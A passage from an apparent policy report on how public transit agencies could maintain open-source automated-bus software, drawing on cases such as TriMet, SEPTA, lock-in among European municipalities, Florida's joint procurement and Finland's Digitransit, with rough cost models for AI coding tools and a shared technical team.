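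Open code can help an agency when a developer closes, as it did for TriMet. Mapzen, a Samsung subsidiary, was improving Pelias, a program that turns addresses into map coordinates, for TriMet's trip planner. Samsung shut Mapzen in January 2018. Most of the Pelias team then founded a new company and finished the job for $180,000, which was $20,000 under budget because Samsung had waived its earlier invoices. According to the project's final report, Pelias was already open-source and TriMet kept using it, although the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Agencies can use Open-Source Software (OSS) to respond flexibly and efficiently* (2020) describes a switch from a proprietary system to an open-source replacement.

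The public licence let anyone continue the work on Pelias, but TriMet avoided a delay because the same developers continued it. According to the white paper, new engineers would have needed time to learn the code. Navya's software probably also survived because its developers were kept on.

These projects are weakest at maintenance. One person told the white paper's researchers that new features easily attracted grants and programmers, but "boring" routine maintenance was much harder to fund. In 2019, volunteers still did most of the reviewing of other people's changes.

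### How driving differs from trip planning

A mistake in a trip planner may make a passenger miss a connection, but a mistake in an ADS can injure someone. According to the white paper, a similar distinction applies to security, since an attack on a trip planner would mostly interrupt the service, while software that can affect safety needs a stricter review.

This difference makes testing much more expensive. TriMet could release a trial version of its trip planner to the public and correct it as people reported problems. No agency could responsibly do that with a new pedestrian detector. TriMet's whole project cost about $1 million, including $360,000 for the trip planner itself. An agency could spend that much on one full-size automated test bus, before paying staff to test it on a track.

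Driving software is also harder to share. Trip planners read timetables in a common format, so an improvement that TriMet pays for in Oregon also works in Florida. But a braking improvement for one bus may be wrong for another that weighs twice as much. The transit projects are therefore good evidence that agencies can govern shared software and find money for it, but they provide little evidence about whether agencies could keep an ADS safe.

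### SEPTA's repair shop

*Fix Your Own Circuit Boards* (Brown, 2013) reports that SEPTA's Woodland Electronic Repair Shop repaired tens of thousands of circuit boards and other assemblies from trains over 30 years. Many of the units it received were not defective, and many others needed only inexpensive parts. According to a SEPTA analysis cited in Raschke's *Traction motor, HVAC unit, AVL system?*, outside repair would have cost more than twice as much.

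Brown was defending his own agency's shop against industry critics, so his account may be favourable to it. But SEPTA has kept the shop going, and its *Rail Vehicle Electronic Technician (0843)* (2025) advertised a job there in April 2025.

The shop depends on SEPTA's purchasing specifications, which require vendors to supply the test equipment, documentation and training that technicians need to repair circuit boards. SEPTA's engineers never wrote a specification for one train-control system, which the agency received as compensation under a contract for subway cars. SEPTA knew from the start that it would be unable to repair the system's boards. They were also too complex and too important for safety for SEPTA to draw up plans that another manufacturer could follow. SEPTA had to buy replacements from the original maker, and the price of one class of parts, apparently these boards, rose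 94 percent in two years.

An agency can avoid the purchasing mistake, but the safety problem is worse with driving software. A repaired circuit board should do exactly what it did when new, and a technician can check that on a test bench. But repairing a program changes what it does, so someone has to decide whether the new behaviour is safe.

The cheapest part of SEPTA's work would transfer well to automated buses. Two technicians with diagnostic tools and recordings could find out whether a dirty lidar, a loose camera bracket or a software fault is making a bus brake unnecessarily. They would not need source code, and the agency could avoid waiting for the supplier whenever a bracket came loose. JTA signed an agreement with a local college in February 2025 for internships and courses in automotive technology, which might eventually produce such technicians.

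### Open code with only one supplier

An agency without engineers can hire a firm to maintain open-source software, provided more than one firm can do the work. *Soft-lockins in Public Sector Acquisitions of Open Source Software-solutions* (Persson and Linåker, 2024) describes more than 190 municipalities in an EU country that depended on a single company even though their software was open-source.

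The software provides online forms for services such as building permits. Five municipalities had it developed in an EU-funded project that began in 2012. Its licence requires any company that offers a modified version as an online service to share its changes, but the original developer is still the only company that offers it as a hosted service.

Persson and Linåker conducted nine interviews with eight people, including municipal staff, the head of technology at a would-be competitor and the developer's founder. They also used meeting minutes and two technical reports. Both researchers already knew the project well, which may have influenced their interpretation. They studied only one platform in one country, so their findings don't establish how common the problem is, but the causes they found could easily arise with driving software.

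Some causes were technical. The public code had no automated tests, poor instructions for building the program and no clear list of the other software it needed. A potential competitor reported these problems in 2019, and a municipality with its own developers found mostly the same problems in 2022.

The municipalities created other obstacles themselves. Their tenders required bidders to have between two and twenty earlier customers, which only the existing supplier had. They often extended contracts instead of inviting new bids. Because nobody agreed on who was responsible for maintaining the public code, the supplier was supposed to review its competitors' contributions, and the competitors did not want a rival to inspect their work. Most municipalities were also satisfied with the supplier and feared that a change would make things worse.

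The supplier's founder disputed part of the criticism, saying that the company ran its tests internally and had improved the documentation in 2019 but heard nothing more about it until 2022. The people interviewed generally wanted a neutral organisation to take charge of the code, as the association OS2 does for more than 80 of Denmark's 98 municipalities. Persson and Linåker also recommend that contracts require documentation, tests and a list of dependencies, and that tenders leave room for new suppliers.

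A transit agency that buys an Autoware bus could repeat these mistakes. If its maintenance tender required experience with three earlier driverless services, it would exclude nearly every firm except the bus's supplier. The agency would do better to ask bidders to build the software from the public code and fix a known fault on a test bus.

### How much AI coding tools could save

AI coding tools could remove many of the technical obstacles. Engineers can use them to trace which parts of an unfamiliar program depend on a setting, draft missing documentation, write tests and list the differences between two versions. The tools could also help an agency move its own changes to a new release of Autoware faster.

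The overall saving depends on how much of the work happens at a desk. Let s be the share of the total cost that goes into reading code, programming and writing tests, and suppose the tools make that share k times cheaper. The remaining cost, as a fraction of the original, is

C = (1 − s) + s / k.

If desk work is 40 percent of the cost and becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls to 64 percent of the original. Even if desk work were free, the agency would still pay the other 60 percent for test drives, the safety case and any approval the law requires. These shares are assumptions and vary with the task. For a change like the smaller kerb gap, the tools would save almost nothing because nearly all the work is testing.

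Agencies could gain more by using the tools to check the supplier's work. If the contract gives an agency access to the source code, one engineer could use the tools to compare an update with the previous version and look for changes the supplier's description leaves out. A small agency could never have afforded the staff to do this by hand. The agency would still have to test any retrained neural networks by running them on images.

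The tools also bring risks. If an engineer uses the same tool to write a program and its tests, a misunderstanding about the bus may end up in both, and the tests will pass. People who know the route should therefore write some of the test scenarios themselves. A licence may forbid the agency from sending the supplier's code to an outside AI service, in which case it would have to run a model on its own computers. Attackers can use similar tools, so an agency with an open-source ADS may have less time to install security fixes.

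Cheaper programming also lowers suppliers' costs, which could make them more willing to keep supporting an older version or a small fleet. That would help agencies that never work on the code themselves.

### Buying together

Agencies could remove some of the other obstacles by buying together, and Florida's transit agencies took a step towards this in November 2024. The Jacksonville Transportation Authority's *JTA Board Approves Shortlist for Statewide Procurement of Autonomous Transit Vehicles* (2024) announced that any public body in the United States could use a five-year statewide contract with ADASTEC, Beep and May Mobility. Members of the state's public transport association helped assess the bidders.

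A town that uses this contract avoids much of the work of running its own tender. But the contract does not combine agencies' orders, since its total value depends on what each agency buys. A town that wants two shuttles still has little influence over the software terms and relies on JTA having negotiated good ones for everybody.

The choice of suppliers has also become narrower than the list suggests. Mass Transit's *ADASTEC and Beep partner for scaled autonomous transportation solutions* (2025) reports that the companies now combine ADASTEC's driving software with Beep's supervision platform. Roman (2026) reports in *Biz Briefs* that Beep merged a year later with Freebee, which runs on-demand electric shuttles. A five-year contract should therefore specify what happens to software rights and support if a supplier merges.

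In May 2026, UITP called for agencies to buy jointly, including across borders, and to pool their orders around common standards. This would give manufacturers the volume they need and could reduce the price of each vehicle. It would also give buyers a better chance of getting escrow or a documented control interface.

UITP also warns that harmonising too early may hinder innovation and make services less responsive to local needs. If 40 agencies chose the same ADS and its supplier left, they would all need a replacement at once. But a new supplier would have much more reason to adapt its software for 400 identical buses than for ten. Agencies could limit the risk by agreeing on a control interface and contract terms while buying from more than one ADS supplier.

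### A shared technical team

Joint purchasing gets agencies better terms, but they still need people to use them. A group of agencies could employ a technical team to do the work that is the same for every member:

| Task | What the team could do for all members | What each agency would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Review updates | Compare versions, run common scenarios and recommend restrictions | Test the update on its own route and decide whether to accept it |
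| Hold escrow | Keep the deposit and check that the program can be rebuilt from it | Secure its own right to use the software, and keep its maps and settings |
| Test vehicles | Measure braking, steering and detection on one bus of each model | Try the bus at its own stops with an attendant |
| Investigate incidents | Replay recordings and look for similar events elsewhere | Save the recordings and interview witnesses |

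Suppliers might prefer this arrangement, because one team under one confidentiality agreement is less likely to leak source code than 40 separate agencies.

The cost per bus would be

c = (F + A · L) / N,

where F is the cost of the team, A the number of agencies, L the cost of each agency's local work and N the total number of buses. As an example, ten engineers with test buses and track time might cost $3 million a year, and each agency might spend $50,000 on local work. For 40 agencies with ten buses each, this comes to $12,500 per bus. An agency that did everything alone would pay $305,000 per bus. If the group used five different driving systems, and each one after the first added $1 million, the cost would rise to $22,500, which is still well below the assumed saving of $40,000 on drivers.

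Few groups of agencies could pool 400 automated buses today. A realistic team might start with three people who test updates, share incident reports and leave all programming to the suppliers.

Finland has a working model for sharing the cost of transit software, though for journey planning rather than driving. *Case Study of Digitransit* (Gates, 2025) describes an open-source journey planner, built on OpenTripPlanner, that three public bodies develop together: Helsinki's transport authority, the state traffic management company Fintraffic, and Waltti Solutions, which belongs to the Helsinki authority and 22 urban regions. Each of the three pays a third of the annual budget, and a city that wants an extra feature has to fund it separately.

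The three partners make major decisions unanimously, which can delay new features. A group that maintained driving software could not wait for every member to agree if its buses were slow to brake. Its members could instead let its software team restrict the buses in an emergency, as a supplier might.

Public bodies can also find it hard to pay for shared staff. Entur, Norway's state-owned journey-planning company, wanted to join other organisations in hiring an independent project manager for OpenTripPlanner. Its representative told Gates that financing the post would be no problem, but procurement law made it complicated to release the money. Agencies that want a shared team may therefore need to set up a jointly owned company, as the Finnish regions did with Waltti.

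Two German versions of Digitransit, a journey planner, lapsed when their funding ended. The town of Herrenberg had a grant for only a few months and no real plan for maintenance afterwards, and a later project in Brandenburg stalled for similar reasons. An interviewee described the Herrenberg version as "kind of rotting because nobody really maintained it." For a journey planner, the lack of maintenance meant an outdated website. Agencies that share a team for driving software would need to commit money for as long as the buses run, with enough in reserve to keep the engineers if one agency leaves.
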